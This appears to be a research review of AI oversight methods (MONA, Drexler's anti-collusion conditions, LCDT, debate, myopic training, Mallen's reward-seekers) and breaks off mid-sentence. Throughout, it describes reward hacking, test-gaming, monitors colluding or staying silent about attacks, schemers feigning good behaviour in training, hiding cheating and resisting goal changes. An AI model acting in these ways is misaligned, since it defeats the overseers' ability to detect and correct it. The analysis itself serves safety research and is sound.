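That could mean that learned approval is safe but greatly reduces performance, or, as Heath notes, that the agent had learned too little to cheat. His training runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had a single run. An agent that nearly always fails to push one box into a hole is unlikely to push in two and get around a camera as well. Longer runs could lead to competence or to cheating, so until someone does them, the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

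### The cost of short-horizon training

In theory, MONA can match any policy. If the overseer's approval equals the reward that the best possible policy would later collect, an agent that maximises its immediate reward plus approval is optimal over the whole task. But an overseer who predicted rewards that well would also approve of any hack that earned them, so this case recreates the incentives of ordinary training.

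A second, more useful theorem assumes that the approval equals the reward a human expert would go on to collect from the new situation. The MONA agent then does at least as well as the expert everywhere, because at each step it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. An agent that imitates the expert perfectly can only equal her. The theorem is about measured reward, so it is reassuring only to the extent that the reward measures the right thing.

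Agents trained with MONA miss plans that are excellent for reasons the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder at first but turned out to be brilliant. They think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move hard or impossible to learn.

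Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that this was the best example. Lee took the move seriously when he returned to the board, and commentators found it unusual but not foolish, so a strong player might have given it a fair rating. Filan thought some openings discovered by programs would be harder to approve, because their point becomes clear only about ten moves later. He suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's judgements and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected that such training could produce clearly superhuman play, because people can recognise good moves that they wouldn't have found. He said that he also finds research proposals much easier to judge than to invent.

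Looking further ahead doesn't always help, either. In a counterexample that Lindner described, one route gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 over three steps, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first route and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second route and ends with −91. This is why the paper contains no theorem that a longer horizon always brings more reward, or that a shorter one always prevents hacks of a given length.

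Developers also have to choose how much work counts as one step, because MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a step. In the test-writing task, some agents wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step in which the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. That step might be long for a weak model and very short for a strongly superhuman one, though nobody knows how short.

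For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended closer monitoring rather than MONA, because those systems could do limited damage and developers could still expect to notice reward hacking and correct it. They reserved MONA for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable or where models might be able to copy themselves. Lindner said a few months later that the team had hoped for a realistic demonstration and hadn't achieved one.

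### Training on long tasks in 2026

Chatbot training from human feedback has long been close to MONA. People, or a model that predicts their ratings, judge a single response, and training optimises that response by itself. The two methods differ when a model works through many steps. Developers often reward individual steps, a practice called process supervision. Lindner recalled that some researchers once used this term for almost exactly what MONA does, but by 2025 it usually meant rewarding each step and then optimising the sum. In the paper's three main experiments, ordinary training also optimised the sum of step rewards, and the agents still cheated.

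More recent surveys describe much the same practice. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes adding step-by-step progress signals to rewards for the final outcome to speed up learning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists many methods that score steps, and several also reward the result. One of these trains a model to write database queries and rewards both the steps and whether the finished query works. MONA, by contrast, keeps final results out of the approval for earlier steps.

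The training in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026) closely resembles MONA but lacks its main feature. A model holds conversations with a simulated user, and a reward model scores each reply from the conversation up to that point, without seeing what follows, much as a MONA overseer would. But training then optimises the mean score of the whole conversation. In a conversation of ten replies, if the first reply scores 0.2 less but raises each of the nine later scores by 0.05, the total increases by 0.25, so training can reinforce that reply, whereas MONA would discourage it.

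The model learned to exploit its rewards. Its scores from the reward model kept rising, while its results on a separate evaluation improved at first and then declined. This isn't clear evidence that MONA would have helped, because the model used some of the same tricks as when it trained on single replies, such as packing several questions into one message. Those tricks raise the reward within a single step, and MONA doesn't prevent exploits of that kind.

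Good approval is also hard to provide. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* notes that accurate step rewards require expert knowledge and careful annotation, and that every added reward gives the model something else to exploit. A developer who trains a model on the final result of a day's programming may need only an automatic check that the software works. If she uses MONA with hour-long steps, she needs a judgement of each hour's work that includes a forecast of how useful that work will be.

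## Arranging several agents so that collusion is hard

MONA works on one agent at a time and requires judging every step carefully. A designer who combines several agents can also choose how many there are, how alike they are, what they can observe and what each one gains by exposing another. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that such choices can make collusion fragile even among superintelligent systems. He considers systems that answer questions and check each other's answers, and he accepts that any of them might answer deceptively in pursuit of unintended goals.

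### Drexler's conditions

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler lists six conditions that help collusion and six that hinder it. The last column of the table below connects them to the routes to collusion in Christiano's cookie game.

| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | What the hindrance blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents | Agreeing on terms that suit everyone |
| A pact works even if some agents refuse | One refusal ruins the pact | Coalitions of only some of the agents |
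| Agents with similar histories and aims | Agents with different histories and opposed aims | Cooperating because "the other will choose as I do" |
| Free communication between any pair | A few limited channels | Bargaining, promises, signals and reading each other's reasoning |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions with little to observe | Punishing a betrayal in a later round |
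| Common knowledge of these circumstances | No shared knowledge of facts that matter for strategy | Predicting or simulating the other agents |

Only the single-move condition concerns time, and it applies to the game rather than the agents. If two agents interact only once, neither can punish the other later, however patient they are. Drexler's case therefore doesn't depend on act-based agents. He asks what would make collusion a losing strategy for "even the most self-interested superintelligent AI", which could well be goal-directed. Christiano's short-sighted agents would provide the same protection against collusion even in a repeated game, so a designer can use both.

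Each condition fails to prevent some kinds of collusion. Diversity stops agents from reasoning as copies of each other, but two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, because each can prove from the other's code that the other will cooperate. Limiting communication would prevent this by hiding the code, but it wouldn't stop two copies from cooperating without exchanging a message. Having many agents makes it harder for them all to agree on terms, but helps little if two of them can do the damage without the others.

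Drexler thinks most of the conditions that hinder collusion are ones designers would want anyway. Several competing proposers and critics should produce better answers, and sparse communication reduces unwanted dependencies between components. If a designer applies a fixed model to a series of problems, each decision is a single move made without memory of the earlier ones.

When Drexler posted a version of the argument in 2022, a commenter doubted that such arrangements were practical. The commenter objected that developers deploy many models over the internet, where it is hard to limit communication, and that the most powerful language models share a great deal of knowledge because they learn from much of the text ever written. Drexler replied that each objection shows only that one of the mechanisms might fail in some systems, not that every arrangement fails. That is correct, but training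 on the same text weakens two of his conditions, diversity and the lack of shared knowledge, in the models a designer would most want to use.

The conditions are also still largely untested as general rules. The Cooperative AI Foundation seeks to fund research on what makes collusion easier or harder. Its examples include the agents' similarity, number, objectives and forms of communication, which are nearly the same conditions that Drexler lists.

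### How much twenty critics help

Suppose that 20 critics examine a plan, that any one of them can ruin a pact by exposing it, and that each would do so with probability 0.2. If they decide independently, the pact survives with probability

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

or about 1%. If all 20 think alike, either all of them expose the pact or none does, so it survives with probability 80%, just as it would with one critic. If the designer builds the 20 from four different models, with five identical copies of each, the probability is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

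Even a small chance of a common failure matters a lot. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something the critics share makes them all decide alike, and that they otherwise decide independently. The pact then survives about 9% of the time. Adding critics would hardly help, because the common failure alone contributes 8 of those 9 percentage points. Drexler accepts that designers must sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information, but he adds that some constraints work even on copies. For example, an auditor can restart a system from a saved state and test it under different conditions.

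The 0.2 chance that a critic exposes the pact may also depend on what it expects the other critics to do. Suppose a critic earns 1 point for exposing the pact and g points if the pact succeeds. If it expects each of the other 19 to stay silent with probability 0.8, the chance that all of them do is only 1.4%, so silence is the better choice only if g is at least about 69. If it is sure that the others will stay silent, silence is better whenever g is above 1. A designer can make exposure more attractive by rewarding it more and by keeping critics uncertain about each other. But critics that can predict each other well might all settle on silence, and the calculation with independent critics would no longer apply.

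One commenter objected that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup. Drexler answered that defectors make large human conspiracies harder, and that designers can deliberately make AI systems diverse. Both can be right, depending on how many participants the plot needs. Suppose each agent would independently join with probability 1/2. If the plot needs five members, the chance of recruiting enough is about 3% with five agents and more than 99% with 20. If it needs every agent, the chance falls from about 3% with five agents to about one in a million with 20. Adding agents makes the system safer only if each new agent can stop the plot and doesn't also provide another possible recruit.

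### Christiano's design choices

Christiano's Arbital post contains a similar list, and he says Drexler had also raised most of the items. Besides splitting decisions among short-sighted agents, he suggests keeping goals out of an agent's internal reasoning. He doesn't expect this to make the agent much less capable. If act-based design works at all, developers can probably use it inside the agent wherever they would otherwise use goal-directed reasoning.

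He also points out that designers choose how to optimise an agent as well as what to optimise it for, so they can try to prevent collusion without including that aim in the agent's score. When Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of an environment, for instance, they left the rewards unchanged but made it harder for a learner to benefit from its own earlier cooperation. Designers can also use their choice of optimisation method to influence how an agent reasons and which decision theory it follows.

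Another option is to find situations in which the agents would collude and train them not to. Christiano expects people to struggle to invent cases that would convince a sophisticated learner, or to spot collusion that it has a motive to hide. He would therefore have other AI systems help, but those systems must not collude with the learner. If the learner can tell invented cases from real ones, it can behave well in training and still collude in real ones.

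Christiano thinks these measures make designs with conflicting objectives worth considering, but he still worries about collusion. He would rather rely on his analysis of what training selects for.

### An agent that ignores its influence on others

There is one worked-out example of choosing a decision theory, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) by Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger. It proposes a stricter kind of short-sightedness than a discount factor of 0. Krueger and colleagues had found that agents with a discount factor of 0 could still learn to cooperate with their later selves.

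LCDT stands for "lonely" causal decision theory. Ordinary causal decision theory chooses the action with the best effects, using a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. An LCDT agent first cuts the last arrow on every path from its decision to any other agent's decision, or to a later decision of its own. It then expects everyone else to respond as if its action had a fixed set of odds, whatever it actually does.

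In the repeated cookie game, a patient LCDT agent might have a partner that will stop all the agent's thefts once the agent interferes. The agent may know this, but when it decides, it treats the partner's behaviour tomorrow as the same whether or not it interferes today. Interfering earns 1 more point now and seems to lose no points later, so the agent interferes at any discount factor. LCDT therefore prevents collusion through repeated play without making the agent care less about the future.

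Shimi and Hubinger mainly wanted to prevent deception. In one of their test problems, an agent can't tell whether an overseer is watching. Bad behaviour earns it a reward of 1 if watched and 4 if not, so an ordinary planner has some reason to behave well and wait. An LCDT agent doesn't believe that good behaviour will affect the overseer, so it misbehaves immediately. Developers would see this during training and could correct it.

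The main drawback of LCDT is that an agent using it sees no point in telling anyone anything. It wouldn't ask a person to open a door, because it doesn't expect the request to change what the person does. If a person rates its actions, it is indifferent between them, because it assumes its choice doesn't affect the rating. LCDT therefore works badly for an approval-directed agent whose approval comes from a human decision. A reviewer that used LCDT would stop a theft itself but wouldn't expect any benefit from reporting one, unless its score depended directly on the report rather than on anyone's response.

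Shimi and Hubinger suggest using LCDT for imitation instead. The agent would work out what a trusted person would do and do the same, which doesn't require influencing anyone. For difficult tasks, it would imitate an idealised person who can consult copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies. Commenters replied that the agent might have to build agent-like parts inside itself to simulate such a group. It would then treat those parts as beyond its influence and could make poor decisions about its own simulation. Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern.

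The commenters raised several other problems:

- Suppose the agent burns a kite that someone is flying. It has to predict that the person is as likely to go on flying the kite as before, even though the kite no longer exists. Hubinger accepted this inconsistency, because it appears only when the agent makes a decision and not when it learns about the world.
- The agent ignores any harm that it does through other agents' choices, so it might accept a terrible result of that kind for a tiny gain elsewhere. It might even delete itself to free disk space, because it assumes that its future self will act the same regardless. Hubinger's answer was again that developers would see this in training.
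- It can't plan to change which of two buttons a person presses, but it can swap what the buttons do.
- It has to know which parts of the world are agents. If it models a person as a collection of cells, none of which is an agent, it has no reason to avoid manipulating her.
- It can still make long plans that don't pass through another agent's decision. For instance, it might start building a factory because it already expects its future self to continue the work.

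LCDT also doesn't rule out the simulation route that Christiano described. One commenter imagined a hostile agent that runs a thousand simulations of the LCDT agent and has a simple program reward a particular action in each. Because the program isn't an agent, the LCDT agent would consider how its own action affects the rewards, and might take the rewarded action in case it was in one of the simulations.

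Another commenter judged LCDT about as useful and as imperfect as a limited time horizon or a steep discount. That seems fair for a system of agents that check one another. LCDT gives a strong result in the cookie game, but it relies on a correct list of agents and removes a critic's reason to persuade anyone.

### Opposed objectives

The last option on Christiano's list is to give two agents nearly opposite goals. The designer sets up a zero-sum game, in which whatever one agent gains the other loses, so that each would show the desired behaviour when playing against the best possible opponent. Generative adversarial networks have this structure, and so does debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge and the more convincing one wins.

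If the winner of a debate gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −1, no agreement can make both debaters better off, because their rewards always add up to 0. But this is true only of the game as designed. In practice, a judge and some software assign the rewards, and if the debaters could change that set-up, both might receive a high reward. Christiano therefore calls such goals only nearly opposed, though he still expects it to be difficult for two agents in this position to find a change that benefits both.

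How much they could gain depends on how far ahead they look. Suppose two evenly matched debaters expect 0 from each normal debate. They have a joint scheme to corrupt the scoring, which works with probability p and then gives both of them 1 in this and every later debate. If it fails, each gets −1 today and normal debates resume. A debater that exposes the scheme wins today's debate for certain and gets 1, after which normal debates also resume. If the other debater is willing to go along, joining is worth more than exposing when

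p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p) > 1

With δ = 0, this never holds, because a scheme that is certain to work earns 1 point, the same as exposure would. With δ = 0.9, it holds if the scheme has more than about an 18% chance of success, and with δ = 0.99, about 2% is enough. Opposed objectives are therefore a much stronger safeguard when the agents optimise only the present debate.

In the 2022 discussion, a commenter asked why designers couldn't give some AI systems goals that set them against the others. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if two systems had exactly opposite goals, at least one might have an incentive to betray the other. But he thought this would take far more control over a system's goals than current training methods provide. The commenter answered that it is mathematically easy to reverse a goal. Changing the sign of a training score is easy, but it doesn't guarantee that systems trained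 on the opposite scores will have opposite goals.

### Whether smarter agents would find a way

Yudkowsky's example of 20 much smarter entities that would all gain by cooperating comes from his most direct exchange with Drexler, in the same discussion. He considered it arrogant to expect people to make such entities betray each other, since the entities might find a strategy no human had thought of.

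Drexler replied that this wasn't an argument against his proposal. He quoted Christiano's remark that worries about collusion had led people to dismiss many otherwise promising approaches, and said that dismissing them "calls for something like a theorem". Christiano had asked for an explicit argument with explicit assumptions, and Drexler said that seven years later he still hadn't seen one.

Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof. He granted that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would fail to cooperate, just as some possible superintelligence sincerely believes that 222 + 222 = 555. He thought the important question was which systems developers can actually produce with current methods. Drexler replied that the space of intelligent systems is far wider than the space of minds. He treats intelligence as a property, like the ability to predict or solve problems, so he doesn't think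 a highly capable system has to be an agent with aims of its own. He pointed to language models, which can simulate agents although they are trained to predict text.

That example is weaker now than it was in 2022, because developers also train language models with rewards for completing long tasks, but the broader point doesn't depend on it. Yudkowsky assumes that the 20 systems have preferences about the outcome and choose their actions to satisfy those preferences. A system that only scores the plan it is given might have no preference that a pact could satisfy.

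*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023) gives two usual reasons to expect an alliance and describes both as plausible. The AI systems might cooperate because each reasons about how the other reasons, or they might establish trust by inspecting each other's code. Drexler's conditions are aimed at both routes, because they make the systems dissimilar, limit what they can see and deprive them of shared knowledge.

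Yudkowsky would probably answer that a superintelligence could infer what its designers had hidden. Drexler considered a similar case, in which nearly isolated systems infer that others like themselves exist and choose to collude with them. He thought they would also infer that they faced judges and competitors unlike themselves, and would recognise that collusion was risky or infeasible. This is a good reply if the judges really are different and the designer has made them hard to predict, but it is less convincing if the judges come from the same few models.

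Yudkowsky also accepted that fairly weak AI systems might not cooperate, but he asked how such systems could prevent stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that systems he wouldn't call weak could excel at limited tasks such as engineering design, strategic planning and simulated attack and defence. People could use them to build strong defences in advance, which would limit the effect of anything that later, more dangerous systems planned.

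Yudkowsky also objects that AI systems that look for each other's deceptions have to think about minds, adversaries and deception. If he had to choose, he would build one AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds. He considers the critics more dangerous than this, even before they start to cooperate. Having to understand the designer is a real drawback of critics that look for hidden motives, though a reviewer that only tests whether a bridge design will bear its load may not need to.

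Drexler showed at most that some arrangements might resist collusion, and he claimed no more than that. A commenter objected that this standard was unhelpful because researchers have to decide which approaches are most likely to work. The objection is reasonable, but so is Drexler's reply that his methods can supplement work on making each system trustworthy.

### Large ensembles and human organisations

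The researcher Davidad takes a position between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's. He finds Drexler's arguments convincing but thinks they hold only with careful design and large ensembles. He agrees with Yudkowsky that in an unconstrained game between two players, such as debate, the probability of collusion probably approaches 1 as the players become superintelligent. According to *Gaia Network*, Davidad's Open Agency Architecture would use near-human-level AI to build a detailed simulation of the world, then train another AI in it and formally verify that this AI avoids catastrophic outcomes.

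This fits Drexler's conditions, since with two players, each has to agree with only one other, and no third agent can expose them. If the players are also copies of each other that debate repeatedly and see everything the other says, most of the conditions that help collusion are present.

Davidad also gives AI systems jobs in which they can affect how fast an answer arrives but not whether it is correct. For example, a program looking for the cheapest delivery schedule can discard a group of schedules once it proves that none of them can beat the best one found so far. An AI can suggest which proofs to attempt. If its suggestions are bad, the program takes longer, but it still checks every proof, so it never returns a more expensive schedule as the cheapest. Davidad thinks this leaves AI systems a very poor channel for coordinating or seeking power. The method works only when the designer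 can state the problem precisely enough for a program to check the answer.

Drexler later built his conditions into a fuller plan for organising AI. In *The Open Agency Model*, generative models produce varied proposals, different critics help select among them, and other agents carry them out. His 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, compares this to a human organisation. Models compete to propose plans, and people choose between them with advice from other competing systems. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while separate systems monitor budgets, milestones and compliance with rules and report to people. Drexler says that neither the parts nor the whole would amount to "a superintelligent AI". The underlying idea is to get trustworthy answers through checks and balances among diverse AI systems that are untrustworthy but don't cooperate. Drexler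 recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish this idea around 1990.

The conditions are easiest to meet when a system answers separate questions. A designer can send each question to a fresh copy of a model, limit the information it receives and delete the copy afterwards. This is harder when the system carries out a plan. If one agent manages a two-year building project and another audits its budget every month, they have 24 rounds to reward or punish each other, and each needs records of what the other has done. The designer could use a different auditor every month, but each new one would lack some of the knowledge that helps an auditor find problems.

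## Whether training on an immediate objective produces an agent that has only that objective

Christiano's guarantee about regret describes a training process, and a process that doesn't collude might still produce an agent that does. If developers reward a code reviewer only for the flaws it finds today, every training step can depend only on today's score while the reviewer develops a goal for next month and treats today's score as a means to it. The case for short-sighted agents would then not apply to the reviewer, even though it holds for the training.

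To infer that an agent cares only about the objective it was trained on, a designer has to assume that:

- nothing in the development process selects for later results;
- training finds the behaviour with the best immediate score;
- a model that behaves this way has no further goal;
- the model keeps the same goal after training, in situations it has never met;
- an agent that cares only about its present score never acts for the sake of a later one.

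### What the guarantee leaves out

The regret bound limits a learner's total loss over the rounds of training. Once developers stop training, the learner becomes a fixed function, and the bound doesn't cover its loss on new inputs or how it computes its outputs. This matters little for models whose training problem is convex, because they are mostly too simple to plan, such as a weighted sum of the inputs. But a neural network can reach nearly the same score with many different settings of its weights, and the starting weights and the order of the examples affect which settings it reaches. Some of those settings may produce an agent that plans.

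Non-convexity could also protect such a setting once training has found it. Suppose a component's strength can range from 0 to 1, and the network's loss is 1 at full strength, 3 at half strength and 0 without the component. Every small reduction from full strength increases the loss, so training keeps the component even though the network would do better without it. The speculative "genes" in Christiano's Arbital post would create this situation strategically, but it can also arise without any strategy, which is enough to break the assumption that training finds the best immediate behaviour.

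### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, which rewards an agent only for present results, from myopic thinking, in which the agent itself cares only about present results. Myopic training might produce myopic thinking but doesn't guarantee it, and according to the post, nobody has yet defined myopic thinking precisely.

Its main example gives the agent a button to press or leave alone in each episode. Pressing adds 1 to the current episode's reward and subtracts 10 from the next episode's. An agent that presses every time gets −9 in each episode after the first, and one that never presses gets 0. If an agent values the next episode's reward at a fraction δ of this one's, it presses only when δ is below 0.1.

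The designers want the agent to press the button. Pressing represents acting on an unwanted goal at once and letting training correct that goal, while leaving the button alone represents behaving well for now and keeping the goal for later.

Four agents could earn the same rewards in ordinary training and still treat the button differently:

| Agent | Ordinary episode | Episode with the button |
|---|---|---|
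| Cares about this episode and considers only the effects of its action | Scores well | Presses |
| Cares about all episodes | Scores well | Refrains |
| Cares about all episodes and expects training to change it if it refrains | Scores well | Presses while training lasts |
| Cares about this episode and expects its copies in other episodes to choose as it does | Scores well | Refrains |

An ordinary episode ends with a reset, so nothing the agent does affects the next one. All four agents therefore earn the same reward, and training can't favour one over another. Adding the button helps, because training that counts only the present reward reinforces pressing it. This training would correct the agent that refrains from pressing for the sake of later episodes, but would have no effect on the one that presses to avoid correction. One commenter on the post expected it to be extremely difficult,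 if not impossible, to instil short-sighted thinking by rewarding behaviour, at least until researchers know more about which solutions training tends to find.

The last agent in the table cares only about the present and still refrains. It reasons that its predecessor thinks as it does, so they probably make the same choice. If both refrain, it gets 0, and if both press, it gets 1 − 10 = −9. An agent that considers only the effects of its action would press, because its predecessor has already chosen and pressing adds 1 either way.

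Gradient descent should discourage this reasoning about copies, because it holds the previous episode's result fixed when comparing actions, but nothing corrects the agent after training ends (*Non-myopia stories*, 2023). Other training methods may not discourage it at all, as with the Q-learning agents that kept cooperating with their past selves.

Uncertainty can have a similar effect without any reasoning about copies. In a variation on the example, pressing takes 10 from every agent that acts after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it has reached will press only if it thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000. This is true even if the agent cares only about its present reward.

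*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, under which an agent would always betray its copies, always assume it knows where it is, and never turn itself into another kind of agent. Ordinary causal decision theory has some of these properties but not the last, because an agent that follows it can foresee doing better in many situations if it reasons differently, which gives it a motive to change. One commenter thought that giving an AI the required beliefs about its own situation would be about as hard as aligning it.

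A short horizon also doesn't determine what an agent wants. An agent could care only about the present moment and still want to leave the button alone, and any sequence of actions fits some short-sighted goal. According to the post, such goals are unlikely in practice, but because they are possible, knowing an agent's horizon is never quite enough to show that the agent is safe.

### Selection by later results

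Developers can also select for later results without noticing. Krueger and colleagues showed this by replacing the worst of their short-sighted learners with copies of the best. They call an incentive "hidden" if a learner wouldn't come to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. Their experiments were meant to show that changing the learning algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even when the rewards stay the same.

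The copying acted as an outer loop around each learner's own training, and it produced cooperation in their Prisoner's Dilemma even though that training favoured defection. To find out why, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with an outer loop that adjusted agents to raise their total reward over a set number of steps. With this loop, cooperation appeared only when the total covered more than one step. But copying the best agents produced cooperation even when it happened after every step. The researchers suspect that in that case the outer loop was responding to the same correlation between present and past cooperation that had misled the Q-learning agents.

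In the simulated news service, with 20 recommenders and copying every ten steps, accuracy rose faster, but what users liked and which users stayed also changed faster. Among systems with more than 60% accuracy, those with the outer loop changed their users more than equally accurate systems without it. The simulation included these effects by design, so the experiment shows that an outer loop can strengthen such changes, not how often they occur in real services.

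Each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma had only one adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting, so none of them could plan ahead. They behaved as if far-sighted because a process outside them had selected for that behavior. A designer who wants agents to check one another has to guard against this kind of selection as well as against agents that plan.

*Non-myopia stories* treats ordinary tuning of a training set-up as a weak outer loop, and leaves open whether this loop selects strongly enough to matter. Keeping the best of 100 training runs provides at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of selection. That is far too little to build a planner from nothing, but it could be enough to select a planner if a few of the runs had already produced one.

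### How a short-term reward could favour a long-term goal

Even without an outer loop, a training signal may depend on forecasts of the distant future. *Non-myopia stories* credits this point to the researcher Richard Ngo and illustrates it with a model that adds features to a program. A programmer scores each feature immediately by guessing how many users it will bring. The model learns to make the same forecast and choose the features with the highest predicted numbers, so it appears to be working for long-term growth.

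*Non-myopia stories* concludes, a little too strongly, that such a model has long-term goals. A model that chooses features for the programmer's rating has no reason to pursue growth in ways she would dislike, while one that chooses them for the growth itself does have a reason. But both earn the same rewards as long as the model's forecasts agree with hers, so training doesn't select between them. This is a particular problem for MONA because the overseer's approval is such a forecast.

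A long-term goal may also be simpler than an immediate one. *Non-myopia stories* uses the example of an AI that earns a reward each evening for the stamps it has collected that day. "Collect stamps" is a shorter rule than "collect stamps until 11:59 tonight", so if training tends to find simple rules, the AI may learn the one without the deadline.

Evan Hubinger, one of the two researchers behind LCDT, has argued that a short-term reward can directly favour a longer horizon. Suppose the stamp collector wants only blue stamps, so it collects 60 stamps a day when it could collect 100. It understands that training will change its goal, but it cares only about today, so it has no reason to prevent this. If it came to care about blue stamps in future years, it would have a reason to collect all 100 now, to keep training from changing its goal. Lengthening its horizon would therefore raise today's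 score. Correcting its goal would also raise the score, but might require a larger change to the network.

Gradient descent improves a model through small changes. If a collector's concern for the future is still too weak to change its behavior, it collects 60 stamps, as before, and nothing in the training signal strengthens that concern. The argument therefore seems to work only if the model already cares about the future to some extent, or if one small change to the network can have a large effect on its time horizon.

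A commenter questioned whether this training would produce an agent with a goal at all. The result might be a collection of habits that resemble whatever led to stamps in the past. Another commenter replied that a model able to plan would outperform one relying on habits, because it could adapt before its rewards fell. How much this advantage matters probably depends on how often the training tasks change.

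### One action, one episode or longer

In 2026 much of this debate concerned reward-seekers, trained models that aim at the reward itself rather than at what their designers meant to encourage. *Fitness-Seekers*, by Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes several kinds of reward-seeker by how broad their aims are.

The narrowest kind of model cares only about the discounted return on its present action. Mallen thinks such a model would find it nearly impossible to take control of anything with one action, and that collusion across actions may be less of a concern because the model can plan so little within each one. A model whose action gained control of the reward system would also have no selfish reason to reward the earlier actions that had helped it.

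He doesn't find this very reassuring, because repaying them would take almost no sacrifice by then. A slight regard for the other actions, or a habit of accepting deals that offer a lot for very little, could be enough to motivate repayment. MONA favours this kind of model over one that cares about a whole episode, but it only removes an incentive, and Mallen notes that it could also produce a mix of other drives.

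The usual example of a reward-seeker is a model that cares about its reward for the current episode. If developers use it to monitor another copy of itself, Mallen expects it to report misbehaviour, because staying silent would risk its own reward to benefit an episode it doesn't care about. He expects this to change once the other copy can carry out attacks that developers couldn't recognise even on careful inspection, because the monitor would then expect no reward for reporting them.

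Mallen uses "episode" to mean the set of actions that share a reward, which may span several conversations or agents. If developers score a program's writer and its reviewer together on the finished project, both are in the same episode. A reviewer that cared only about that episode would have a reason to help the writer get a bad program accepted. Protection against this kind of collusion depends as much on scoring the agents separately as on their having short-term objectives.

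Mallen also describes a model that wants to be deployed, meaning put into use by developers, and would give up reward now to achieve this. As a monitor, it might reason that reporting a copy of itself would lead developers to withdraw them both, so he sees some chance that it would stay silent. Schemers go further, behaving well in training only because it serves a long-term goal. They are the goal-directed agents in Christiano's argument, and they have a reason to cover for one another whenever it helps that goal.

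### Whether a goal beyond the episode would last

A reward-seeker could also care about reward in other episodes, such as all reward received by any copy with the same weights (the internal numbers that training sets). Much writing about AI treats all copies of a model as a single entity with one name, so a model might begin reward training with this broad idea of itself. If its episodes never affect each other, caring about the other episodes doesn't change its behavior, so training wouldn't correct it.

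When episodes do interact, caring about all of them can lower a model's reward. For example, a model might complete a task and then, in a separately scored episode, have to admit any cheating. A model that cares only about the second score admits it, but one that cares about all episodes might hide the trick so that it can keep using it, and would score worse on the confession. Training would then reinforce honesty, though the model might learn to confess only while training continued.

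This is a reason for developers to train agents together with separate scores, though it is weaker evidence about models that developers train alone and combine afterwards. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* similarly predicted that reward-seekers wouldn't collude if developers had trained them in similar enough settings with several agents.

A model that pursues a later goal by scoring well now also has to work out that scoring well serves that goal. Mallen suggests that training might weaken this extra step of reasoning, because it never changes the result. But selection for good results can also favour the later goal. In an earlier Redwood Research piece on what he calls the behavioral selection model, Mallen points out that a competent agent with a long-term goal will try to be selected, because that gives it more influence over the outcome.

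Developers' own tests could add to this pressure. If developers truthfully offer a large reward for bad behaviour, an agent that cares only about the present episode should take it, even if they will then discard the agent, while an agent that wants to survive would refuse. Mallen thinks that developers who keep discarding the models that fail such tests risk ending up with models whose goals are harder to detect.

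He also doubts that a short-term goal would stay dominant after training. A goal of getting reward now gives a model little reason to preserve that goal in its later self, while even a weak long-term goal gives it a reason to preserve itself in that way. Notes and shared memory could then spread the long-term goal between copies. This is a prediction without experimental evidence, but if he is right, finding that a model is short-sighted at release wouldn't establish what its goals will be a year later.

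### Incentives from far away

An agent that cares only about one episode may still act on what it expects to happen years later, because its reward could arrive then. Mallen discusses a monitor that has reason to expect a future AI to reward it for letting an attack through. Once in control, the future AI could do this using very few of its resources, perhaps without having promised anything.

A model may care only about a single episode but be indifferent to when that episode's reward arrives. Mallen speculates that such models might behave like schemers if they expected future AI systems to take over and reward them for helping. A model that also discounts later rewards would ignore one so distant. Mallen also mentions a possibility raised by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that even a short-sighted model might help because it believes it is already in a simulation run by the future AI.

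Whether a monitor stays silent about an attack also depends on the size of the reward. If it expects a reward of 0.9 for reporting the attack and thinks there is a 1% chance of a later reward for silence, the later reward would have to be worth more than 90. If no reward can count for more than 1, a 1% chance is too small. Mallen finds it unclear how worried people should be, and suggests that developers could configure monitoring software not to record the monitor's runs, so that nobody could train on those runs to reward it later. This wouldn't stop a future AI from offering some other kind of reward.

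### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Experiments have begun to test what models learn from reward training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its work. The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four points during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

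Observing the model in training can't answer this, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developers behave alike whenever the two agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore made them disagree. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, implying that the grader prefers one behaviour while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. For a behaviour f, the measure is

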